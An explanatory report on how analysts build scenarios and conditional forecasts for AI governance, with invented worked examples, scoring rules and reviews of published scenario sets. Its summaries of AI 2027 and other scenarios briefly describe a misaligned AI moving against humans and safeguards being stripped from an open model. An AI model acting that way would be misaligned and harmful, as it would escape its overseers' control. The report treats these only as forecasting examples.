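# Scenarios and conditional forecasts in AI governance

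## What is the difference between a prediction, a conditional forecast and a scenario?

AI governance covers the laws, standards, agencies and voluntary promises through which governments and companies try to control how AI systems are built and used. People who work in it often have to guess how the rules will change. A ministry deciding whether to draft a bill, or a company deciding whether to hire a testing team, needs some view of what the law will look like in three or four years. Some analysts name one outcome. Others give a probability, sometimes only on the condition that another event happens first, and others describe a whole course of events. These kinds of statements answer different questions, and a reader who confuses them may fault an analyst for a claim the analyst never made.

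### Terms

A *point prediction* is a single stated value or date for an outcome, with no range or condition attached, such as "The country's AI testing law will take effect in March 2029." It usually summarizes a wider range of possibilities. The textbook section *The statistical forecasting perspective* starts from the set of values a quantity could take, each with its relative probability, and explains that "the forecast" usually means the average of that set. An average works well for tourist arrivals, the textbook's example, but poorly for legislation, because a country either has a testing law or doesn't. A point prediction about a law therefore normally names the most likely outcome.

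An *unconditional forecast* is a probability or estimate that takes every possible course of events into account, such as "There is a 32% chance that the country will have a binding testing law in force at the end of 2029." A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated condition is met, such as "If a serious AI incident happens by the end of 2027, the chance of such a law is 60%."

A *scenario* is a coherent description of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. An example is "The testing bill dies in committee, and the country relies on AI companies' voluntary promises." Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI risk, defines scenarios as combinations of parameters set to particular values, often with a narrative added. A scenario and a conditional forecast can overlap. In *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting*, Sanderson,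 Scherbov and colleagues (2004) noted that policymakers often prefer to think in scenarios, and showed that demographers can assume a particular condition and still give probabilities for what follows.

A *scenario path* is a scenario laid out as a sequence of dated milestones, such as "A serious incident in 2027, a parliamentary inquiry in 2028, a testing law in force by late 2029." This report uses three kinds of path. On *accelerate* paths, governments tighten AI rules faster than they now plan to. On *hold* paths, the rules stay roughly as they are. On *regress* paths, governments weaken, postpone or withdraw them. These are working labels, and published scenario sets use other names.

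A *milestone* is a dated, checkable event whose occurrence or absence changes the probabilities of the paths, such as "By 31 December 2027 a government body officially attributes a serious incident to an AI system." It becomes a *trigger* when someone ties a decision or a review to it in advance, for example "If that attribution comes, the ministry will reopen its draft testing bill within ninety days." Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend such triggers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked and revised. In one of their examples, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios if AI systems substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. As worded, that trigger has no date and doesn't specify who would do the measuring, and it would need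 both before two people could agree on whether it had been met.

### A worked example

The following example is invented. The country and all the numbers are made up, and they describe no real government.

By the end of 2029 the country is in one of three positions. It has a binding law in force that requires developers to test AI systems before deployment (accelerate), or it has only voluntary commitments (hold), or it has cut back duties that existed before (regress). The example assumes that exactly one of these is true; a real forecasting question would need a rule for a country that passes a testing law and repeals some other duty in the same year. The milestone, C, is an officially attributed serious AI incident by the end of 2027. An analyst gives C a probability of 0.3 and holds these beliefs about what would follow:

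| | Accelerate | Hold | Regress |
|---|---|---|---|
| If C happens (probability 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| If C does not happen (probability 0.7) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The unconditional forecast comes from the *law of total probability*. To find the chance of an outcome, multiply its probability under each condition by the probability of that condition, and add up the results:

P(accelerate) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32

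P(hold) = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.09 + 0.35 = 0.44

P(regress) = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.03 + 0.21 = 0.24

The three probabilities must add up to 1. If an editor pressed the analyst for a point prediction, the analyst would have to say "hold" and, by their own numbers, would have a 56% chance of being wrong.

The same arithmetic can lead a forecaster to revise an estimate. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025), a post based on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, describes a hypothetical expert who puts an outcome at about 10% without much thought. The expert then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely the outcome would be with and without it. Combining these estimates gives 13%. The two figures should be equal, and Molly treats the difference as a useful sign that the related event matters to the question.

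Going from the table to the 0.32 is easy, but nobody can go back the other way. All four of the forecasters below, also invented, would publish the same headline number for the testing law:

| What the forecaster believes | P(C) | P(accelerate) if C | P(accelerate) if not C | P(accelerate) overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An incident would push a law through | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| An incident would make no difference | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
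| An incident would split the law's supporters | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| An incident is very likely and would help a little | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

On the day after an incident they would give 60%, 32%, 11% and 35%. With P(C) fixed at 0.3, an overall forecast of 0.32 is compatible with any probability of a law after an incident, from 0 to 1, because some no-incident probability between roughly 0.03 and 0.46 will always bring the total to 0.32. The overall forecast therefore can't help a ministry decide whether to have a bill ready in case of an incident. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a decision-maker learns little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a given course of action would change that chance, and they want forecasters to work from conditional questions instead. The value of asking about a particular milestone depends on both how likely it is and how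 far it would move the forecast.

### Unstated assumptions

Every forecast is in a sense conditional on something, so one can object that the whole distinction is illusory. *The statistical forecasting perspective* writes the quantity to forecast as a variable "given what we know", so even the plainest forecast has a condition. But conditioning on known facts is harmless, because they have already happened. Problems arise when a forecaster assumes other things without writing them down.

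Two people can accept every number in the invented table and still give different probabilities for a testing law. One considers only the most likely course of events, in which no serious incident occurs, and says 20%. The other averages over the cases with and without an incident and says 32%. They give different numbers because the first person has answered a conditional question and labelled the answer as unconditional, not because they disagree about what will happen.

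*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that some of the very wide gaps between expert estimates of AI risk may exist because the experts condition on different scenarios without saying so, for instance on how much companies will spend on safety. This is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often come to very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk, and that substantial disagreement remains even when definitions and information are held constant. Writing the assumptions down would show which disagreements are real, but it would not settle them.

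Stating the condition also helps with warnings. If an analyst predicts a disaster and a government acts on the prediction, the disaster may not happen, and the analyst then looks foolish. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* proposes making two forecasts instead, one for the case in which nobody responds and one for the case in which society does. The government's response then affects which condition comes true but doesn't refute either forecast.

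However, if 2027 ends without an incident, nobody can check the analyst's 60%. Stating a condition also removes only one source of averaging, since the 60% still averages over every election result, court ruling and lobbying campaign that might follow an incident.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 32% for the testing law has to be checked differently from a point prediction, because neither outcome makes it simply right or wrong. Weather forecasters met this problem early, and the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research still lists separate methods for checking deterministic forecasts (an amount of rain), probabilistic forecasts (a chance of rain) and worded outlooks. The usual tool for probabilities is a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the actual outcome into a number.

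The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. If the invented country does have its testing law at the end of 2029, the forecast of 0.32 scores (0.32 − 1)² = 0.46. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

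Log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Here closer to zero is better, and the same forecast scores ln(0.32) = −1.14.

The first of these comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. His formula adds up the squared differences for every category, including both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the value of the yes-or-no version above. He tried it on ten real rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart and said 30% each time would have scored 0.42. A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline like this.

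Brier's worry was that forecasters were playing the system. Under the scoring schemes then in use it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. A *proper* scoring rule removes the temptation: forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q and announces p. The score will be (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is

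q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster announces, and the first term is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. A forecaster whose true belief is 0.32 has an expected score of about 0.22 if she announces 0.32, 0.25 if she announces 0.5, and 0.32 if she announces 0.

The result depends on the square. If the penalty were just the distance between p and the outcome, a forecaster who believed 32% would expect a penalty of 0.44 for reporting it honestly and only 0.32 for announcing zero, so the rule would reward turning a 32% belief into a confident "no". The log score, like the Brier score, is proper, meaning that an honest forecast gets the best expected score. On any single question, a dishonest forecaster can still beat an honest one by luck, which is one reason to score many questions before judging anyone.

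The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how much they penalize near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 10% and another gave it 1%, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98, while their log scores are −2.30 and −4.61. A forecaster who gave it zero gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity. Molly much prefers the log score but admits that the two often differ little in practice.

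### Two traditions

Scenario planning and probability forecasting developed separately, with different aims. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* credits the scenario method to Herman Kahn, a former RAND analyst who founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, and says planners at the oil company Shell drew on the institute's expertise from 1967. One of them, Pierre Wack, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts usually assume a world much like today's and therefore fail just when a company needs them most. His team's scenarios of September 1972 put a disruption of oil supply in 1975; the embargo came in the autumn of 1973. As a point prediction that was two years out, but Wack was trying to change how Shell's managers pictured the oil market. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise holds that Shell's method was never really about predicting the future. By Wack's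 own account, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. In probability forecasting, by contrast, the aim has been accuracy since Brier's rain tables. Its best-known test is a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events, mostly more than a month and less than a year ahead, and the organisers scored them with Brier's original formula. The team of the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won.

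Some people have since tried to combine scenarios and forecasts. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, argued for reconciling the two approaches, which they said are often seen as "at philosophical loggerheads". Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman (2026), in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, propose a procedure. Planners write scenarios as usual, break them down into drivers and observable signals, and turn the signals into questions that later events will settle. Forecasters assign probabilities to those questions. The planners then use the results to revise the scenarios, and they revisit their assumptions when an answer surprises them.

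## How do analysts build scenarios in which AI governance advances or falls back?

Scenario builders usually list what they don't know, then look for combinations of answers that could occur together. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, has published a detailed account of how it built its AI scenarios. In 2023 it wrote a first set of scenarios for 2030, partly to inform the AI Safety Summit that November, and it published a second set in June 2026. Both sets cover AI as a whole, including jobs, security and trade, so a forecaster interested in laws has to pick out the parts about governance.

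### The UK government's method

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the first round, which began with 27 open questions, such as whether people could control AI systems and how much global conflict there would be. The team grouped these into five *critical uncertainties*, factors that are important and highly uncertain: AI capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; how much people use AI; and the geopolitical context.

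The team then gave each of the five critical uncertainties two extreme outcomes for 2030. On the geopolitical axis, for example, countries either share resources and align their AI regulations, or withhold resources and regulate in different directions. GO-Science admits that this is an unrealistic simplification, but it limited the possibilities to 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

To shorten the list, the team checked each outcome against every outcome on the other axes and discarded implausible or incoherent combinations. This technique, *morphological analysis*, saves a lot of work because rejecting one pair of outcomes removes every scenario that contains it. For example, if the team had decided that very capable AI and low use could not go together, that would have removed 8 of the 32 combinations, since the other three axes can vary in 2³ = 8 ways. Experts then voted on the 13 remaining combinations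 to help pick a final five that were diverse and interesting enough. The team wrote a full narrative for each of the five and scored it from 1 to 5 on every axis.

Because the vote was about variety, the number of scenarios that share a feature doesn't show how likely that feature is. Two of the five scenarios have AI capability at the maximum, but GO-Science didn't give such a future a 40% probability, or any other. The set also leaned towards low scores for global cooperation (1, 1, 2, 2 and 3), and GO-Science had deliberately left out largely benign futures. A forecaster who treated these five scenarios as the full range of possibilities would have missed any future in which countries came to cooperate closely on AI.

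GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the same basic method but has six critical uncertainties, because labour displacement now has its own axis. Peer reviewers prompted the change to the old version, which had mixed up how widely people use AI with its effect on their jobs. Each axis now has a five-point scale whose ends mark the plausible range for 2030. Even a 1 on capability means systems substantially better than today's. A 1 on global cooperation means rivalry over AI drives fragmentation and conflict, while a 5 means countries still compete but agree on shared governance standards.

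Six axes with five points each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. GO-Science reports no fresh round of elimination and voting for 2026. Four of the new scenarios are rewritten versions of scenarios from 2023, and the fifth, Augmented Growth, is new, so the 2023 vote still shapes much of the set. The five fall into three capability trajectories, on which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030:

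| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Taken off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

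These scores come from the scenarios' headings. The written descriptions of the charts sometimes differ from them by about a point, which hardly matters in a policy workshop but would matter to anyone grading the scenarios in 2030.

### Leaving out UK policy and likelihoods

Neither set includes any new UK government policy, which is sensible for the purpose. An official who wants to know whether a licensing law would work needs to test it in each of the five worlds, and she can't do that if some of them already include one.

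The GO-Science scenarios leave out action by the UK government, which is what a forecaster of British law wants to predict. Each scenario describes what could happen if the UK did nothing to steer AI before 2030, which GO-Science itself called implausible. Other governments do act in the scenarios. In Take-Off, the leading US companies have merged into a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems, and China has nationalised its AI sector. A forecaster can treat these worlds as conditions and estimate the UK's response herself, for example by asking how likely Parliament would be to pass a testing law if the world looked like Augmented Growth.

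The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the set in a related way. According to GO-Science, it assumed high AI capability, kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and asked how health and care services would cope in each. Dropping the two slow-progress scenarios is fine for a stress test, but in a forecast it would amount to giving them a probability of zero.

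GO-Science also gives no likelihoods. It argues that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, where nobody knows even the range of possible outcomes, and that more data or calculation can't resolve it. Without likelihoods, nobody can get an unconditional forecast from these scenarios. An analyst couldn't fix this by attaching her own probabilities to the five and then multiplying and adding, as in the invented example of the testing law, because the law of total probability requires a set of conditions of which exactly one will come true. GO-Science says that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future will mix elements of them and could move from one to another. The analyst would do better to start from the three capability trajectories, which come closer to being exclusive, and write a rule for borderline cases.

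Likelihood is also hard to keep out of scenarios in practice. The guidance for users suggests considering whether an unexpected shock would make certain scenarios more or less likely. In the report's key findings, GO-Science states what it expects in most futures, for instance that a few large companies will continue to dominate the most advanced AI. So users will form views about probability anyway, mostly without writing them down.

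In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) make a serious case for preparing for crises without using probabilities. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting preparations didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. They instead ask which government capabilities help in many different crises. For each of four classes of threat, they define three yes-or-no axes, write scenarios for the eight possible combinations, and rate each capability in each scenario. In a pilot covering only 13 of 65 capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules, though they describe this ranking as tentative.

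Mengesha and colleagues' main measure is the share of scenarios in which a capability helps. This gives every scenario the same weight, so the results depend on which scenarios are in the library, not on how likely each one is. They acknowledge the danger, noting that 12 of 15 American planning scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities drawn from them. Fixing the axes in advance makes such a bias easier to see but doesn't remove it. They also compared their own scenarios with the five GO-Science worlds and found that each scenario could occur in at least two of those worlds, though most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. Not knowing how likely each scenario is may be tolerable when deciding what to stockpile or whom to train, but predicting whether a law will pass requires an estimate of likelihood.

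### Three other methods

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also used morphological analysis, between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 parameters that could change major policy decisions and kept nine that it considered reasonably independent of one another. It removed public backlash because it acts mainly through other parameters, and job losses because they mostly result from other parameters. Each of the nine is either true or false in a given scenario, which makes 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

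CFG's definitions are more precise than a five-point scale. It defines a "multilateral AI safety agreement" as a binding framework, set up by at least 20 countries or regions including the US, the EU and China, that restricts the development of AI models above a certain threshold. Two people checking in 2030 would probably agree on whether such a framework existed, but they would have more trouble agreeing that global cooperation deserved a 4 on a five-point scale.

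The weak point is how CFG pruned the combinations. It discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, but irrelevance doesn't make a future less likely. For example, CFG left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It said these futures were not unlikely, but left them out because misuse matters more to policymakers. It also ruled out an arms race between the US and China unless AI has started to automate AI research, which removed a quarter of the 512 combinations. That judgement may be right, but it assumes that governments wait for a particular capability before they start to race, which a governance forecaster would want to leave open.

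After feedback from 20 experts, CFG's *The future of AI* presented five scenarios with two endings each. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it. Some scenarios share their opening years until a distinctive event separates them. CFG's estimates of automated AI research are the same in the Arms Race and Diplomacy scenarios until 2027, when a state-backed training run brings a leap in Arms Race and a serious breach halts progress in Diplomacy. Until then, a forecaster could not tell the two scenarios apart by that measure alone.

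AI 2027, published in April 2025 by a small group called the AI Futures Project, is a single dated story with two endings rather than a grid of combinations. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, summarised it in *Introducing AI 2027*. In the story, coding agents get good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The US government brings the AI companies into a relationship like the one it has with defence contractors, China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety. If the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, it could move against humans as early as 2030. If it is aligned, a small group of company owners and US officials ends up with most of the power.

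Dates make a story like this easy to check against events. In a 2021 scenario, the project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had the US restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, and the restrictions came in late 2022. But readers need to know whether a date is the forecaster's median or single most likely year. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the rapid acceleration had moved to 2028 before publication, and that the story stayed in 2027 because this was still his most likely year. Other members of the team had later medians, so 2027 was not the team's central estimate. The median can be later than the most likely year if much of the probability is spread over later years. Suppose someone gives the event a 15% chance of happening by the end of 2026, 25% in 2027, 20% in 2028, and spreads the remaining 40% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the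 chance that the event has happened by the end of that year is only 40%, so the median falls in 2028. Alexander suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

Readers also learn little about other paths from a single story. AI 2027 doesn't indicate what would follow if Congress passed a strict testing law in 2026, or if the US government took notice a year later than it does in the story.

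In spring 2023 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, went further than any of these by turning its scenarios into questions with probabilities. It worked with the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter that year calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. They first wrote four scenarios for 2030, varying how fast AI takes off and whether companies and countries cooperate. In one, "The Pause Perdures", laws and institutions have held AI to roughly the level of GPT-5, then a hypothetical model. In another, "Gatekeeper", an international non-governmental body controls the only superintelligent system and helps enforce a global agreement against rivals.

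Experts then listed developments, or *indicators*, that would push the world towards each picture. The organisers ranked these, matched the top twenty or so with possible US policies and agreements between AI companies, and wrote forecasting questions. Most questions asked either how likely a policy was if a certain development happened first, or how likely a development was if a certain policy was already in place. For example, the median forecast for US limits on the computing power used to train AI was 30% by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and 10% if none did. The median for AI agents that improve their own surrounding software was 67% with restrictions on how language models can make calls to themselves, and 90% without them.

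A government can use numbers like these much more directly than a story, because it can see in advance how much to change its forecast when an event occurs. It can also check them for consistency. If c is the chance of a moderate catastrophe in time for the 2025 question, the first pair implies an overall chance of restrictions by 2025 of 0.1 + 0.2c. The workshop separately gave 15% for restrictions on computing capacity by 2027. If the two questions meant the same restrictions, c could be at most 0.25, since a law can't be less likely by 2027 than by 2025. A value that low is compatible with the participants' 80% estimate for a moderate catastrophe by 2030, but different people may have answered different questions.

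The evidence for these numbers was limited. About 20 people took part, with an average of five or six forecasters per question, and Metaculus warned against treating the results as fully authoritative. The definition of a moderate catastrophe was also broad. A disaster qualified if it led one senior official, such as a foreign minister, from any permanent member of the UN Security Council to express public concern. I suspect some participants had something much worse in mind when they said a moderate catastrophe would triple the chance of a law.

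Other groups have combined scenarios with forecasts in similar ways. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes two scenarios for 2035 and links their milestones to Metaculus questions. (This project is separate from the 2023 workshop, which is also called "AI Pathways".) In the *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, participants wrote their own five-stage scenarios leading to superintelligence. Then, in groups of three, they asked how their timelines would change if they saw another person's scenario come true up to a given stage. The same exercise would work for laws. For example, a ministry could ask its advisers how likely a testing law would be by 2030 if the first two years of an accelerate path had come true.

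### The speed of AI and the direction of the rules

All these scenarios vary how fast AI improves, and it's tempting to assume that governance simply follows, with faster AI bringing either stricter rules or a collapse of them. The published sets don't support either assumption. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score of 3, but score 5 and 1 on global cooperation. A rough sorting of some of the scenarios by both questions fills every cell:

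| AI progress | Governance strengthens | Governance stays weak or falls back |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | The Pause Perdures; Decentralised Mayhem | Open Frontier |
| Steady | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
| Very fast | Gatekeeper | Take-Off |

Decentralised Mayhem is one of the two endings of CFG's slow-progress scenario. A research collective breaks the safeguards of a freely available model. Uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them to launch a wave of automated attacks. The US, the EU and China then hurriedly pass matching laws against publishing large models. AI is less advanced in this ending than in Take-Off, but the rules are much stricter.

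AI governance and capability can each influence the other. In The Pause Perdures, rules hold capability down, whereas in Take-Off the race for capability takes priority over safety. GO-Science writes that highly capable AI could set off an arms race and more fragmentation, but could also prompt countries to cooperate. Because a surge in capability could have either effect, a forecaster has to estimate how likely it is to lead to tighter rules.

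People often overlook a combination that has already occurred in the US, where AI capability rose quickly while rules loosened, at least at the federal level. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that by February 2026 the best systems could complete software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time. The same report says US policy had moved from prioritising safety to a growth-first and unregulated approach.

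Governance has several dimensions, which can move in opposite directions. In AI 2027, the US government becomes far more involved with AI companies while safety gets worse. Analysts building a scenario in which governance accelerates should therefore count the duties developers must meet, not official meetings or state funding.

### Sorting the events of 2025 and 2026

The labels "accelerate", "hold" and "regress" compare a scenario with governments' existing plans, so a scenario's label depends on the date of those plans. The table uses the plans that existed on 1 January 2025. It records laws by the date they are enacted, since they can take effect a year or more later.

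| Event | Status in early October 2026 | Code |
|---|---|---|
| EU Omnibus, duties for high-risk AI | In force since 27 July 2026; duties postponed | Regress |
| EU Omnibus, new bans | Apply from 2 December 2026 | Accelerate |
| European Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Start date of 2 August 2026, set in 2024 | Hold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Accelerate |
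| Illinois SB 315 | Counts only from enactment | Accelerate if enacted with binding duties |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Disputed |

The EU Omnibus needs two rows because it delays some rules and adds a ban. The EU's AI Act of 2024 had set August 2026 and August 2027 as the dates when its duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, would take effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The Omnibus also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. An analyst who gave the whole package one code would have to decide how many months of delay the ban offsets, and analysts would probably disagree on the number.

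From August 2026, the Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the Act. Measured against the plans of January 2025, this is a hold rather than an advance, because the EU had scheduled it two years ahead. Only a postponement or an early start would have counted as a change.

New York's law for developers of the most advanced models is an accelerate milestone by the same test, because it wasn't law at the start of 2025. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. A forecaster who starts today would treat that date as part of the plan, so she would code a hold if the law takes effect on time and a regress if New York delays it.

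Analysts also have to decide at what stage to count a state bill such as Illinois SB 315. Two analysts tracking the same bill could report different totals because one counts it when the legislature passes it and the other waits until it becomes law. Either choice works if the analyst states it in advance.

Analysts need to specify the jurisdiction for each path, because AI governance can advance in New York in the same year that the EU postpones the duties it imposes. Adding up the codes across jurisdictions would therefore be of little use.

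### A resolution rule for the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety that nobody can enforce in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026).

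Analysts could reasonably disagree about how to code this voluntary accord. One could code it as accelerate, because companies that compete fiercely have promised to let outsiders check their work. Another could code it as hold, because it gives no company a new legal duty. A third could code it as regress, on the theory that a voluntary accord takes pressure off Congress to pass a law.

The 2023 workshop shows how such an event can make a question written years earlier hard to resolve. Metaculus reported a median probability of 50% that three of the largest AI labs would issue a joint statement before 2027 "committing to constrain capabilities development or deployment". The wording, at least as reported, doesn't make clear whether a promise to hire an auditor would count as constraining deployment.

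A *resolution rule* states in advance what will count as each answer and which source decides. For American events in this period, one could read:

Coders label an event "accelerate" if an enacted statute, final regulation or signed executive order places a new duty on at least one AI developer and allows a court or public agency to penalise a breach. They label it "regress" if such an instrument repeals, suspends, postpones or overrides an existing duty of that kind. They label all other events, including voluntary promises, "hold". If one instrument does both, coders record its provisions separately. They rely on the official text, even if the signatories or the press describe it differently.

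Under this rule, the accord counts as a hold. If Congress later passed a statute requiring the external audit, with penalties, the statute would count as a separate accelerate event, dated to its enactment. If an executive order cited the accord as a reason to override New York's law, the order would count as regress.

The rule does not account for whether the companies keep their commitments, although a completed voluntary audit may change more than an unenforced law. A tracker who cares about conduct should ask a second question, such as whether at least three of the six companies will publish an external auditor's report by the end of 2027.

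## Do detailed scenarios make forecasts worse?

A detailed scenario can make a forecast worse because each added detail makes the whole story less likely but often more convincing. The drop in probability follows from arithmetic. The evidence that detail persuades comes from experiments, some of them on professional forecasters.

### The cost of each step

Suppose that the invented country has just had its officially attributed AI incident. An adviser writes out a route to a testing law in eight steps: parliament opens an inquiry, the inquiry reports within a year, it recommends compulsory testing, the ministry drafts a bill, the lower house passes it, the upper house passes it, a testing body opens, and the law takes effect by the end of 2029. Each step has an 80% chance if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole route is

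0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

The whole route would have a 43% chance if each step had a 90% chance, and only a 6% chance if each had 70%. Each step would need a chance of about 92% for the route to have a 50% chance.

The analyst in the earlier example gave a testing law a 60% chance after an incident. That is consistent with a 17% chance for the adviser's eight-step route, because the other 43 percentage points come from routes the adviser didn't write down, such as an emergency bill with no inquiry. So a critic can't dismiss a scenario's ending just by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. But a reader who finds the eight steps convincing may well give this one route far more than 17%.

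### Experiments on detail and probability

Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) showed that people often judge that they are, an error they called the *conjunction fallacy*. In their best-known test, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student. 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

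They also tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. But the invasion gave the second group a reason for the break that the first group had to think of themselves.

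The size of the effect depends on how the question is worded. In another of their studies, people estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, and 65% committed the fallacy. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, the figure fell to 25%. Forecasters may therefore avoid some of the error by asking in how many of 100 similar futures an event would happen.

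Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists and non-specialists about the future of Japan and of Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. Participants gave probabilities for broad outcomes, worked through increasingly specific stories leading to each one, and then gave probabilities again. The second set tended to add up to well over 100%, although only one of the outcomes could happen. The exercise most affected "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were normally his better forecasters, but they could see how each story might come true and raised the probability of too many of them. Canada stayed together, so any probability they moved to its break-up made their forecasts less accurate.

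### Support theory

Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) offered an explanation in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description A has some *support*, s(A), meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually judge an event to be more likely when someone *unpacks* its description, that is, lists the possibilities it contains. In one study, students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58% on average. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%.

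A small calculation shows how this produces totals like Tetlock's. Suppose exactly one of three equally likely outcomes will happen, and each has a support of 1 when a story spells it out. Someone judging the first outcome compares it with "anything else". The other two would have a combined support of 2 if each were spelled out, but lumped together they bring less to mind and get only 1.5. The person therefore gives the first outcome a probability of 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40%. The same happens with the second and third, so the total is 120%.

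The Polish example fits the theory too. "A suspension of relations" covers every cause, including an invasion, but a forecaster who doesn't think of an invasion gives that description little support. The theory allows a narrower description to have more support than a broader one, though it doesn't predict when this will happen.

### What the year in AI 2027 meant

AI 2027 shows how much trouble detail can cause even when a scenario's authors have separate numerical forecasts. The year in its title was Kokotajlo's median when drafting began, but by publication it was his *mode*, or most likely year. Much of the rest was an *illustrative path*, a story that makes one possibility concrete but is not the forecast.

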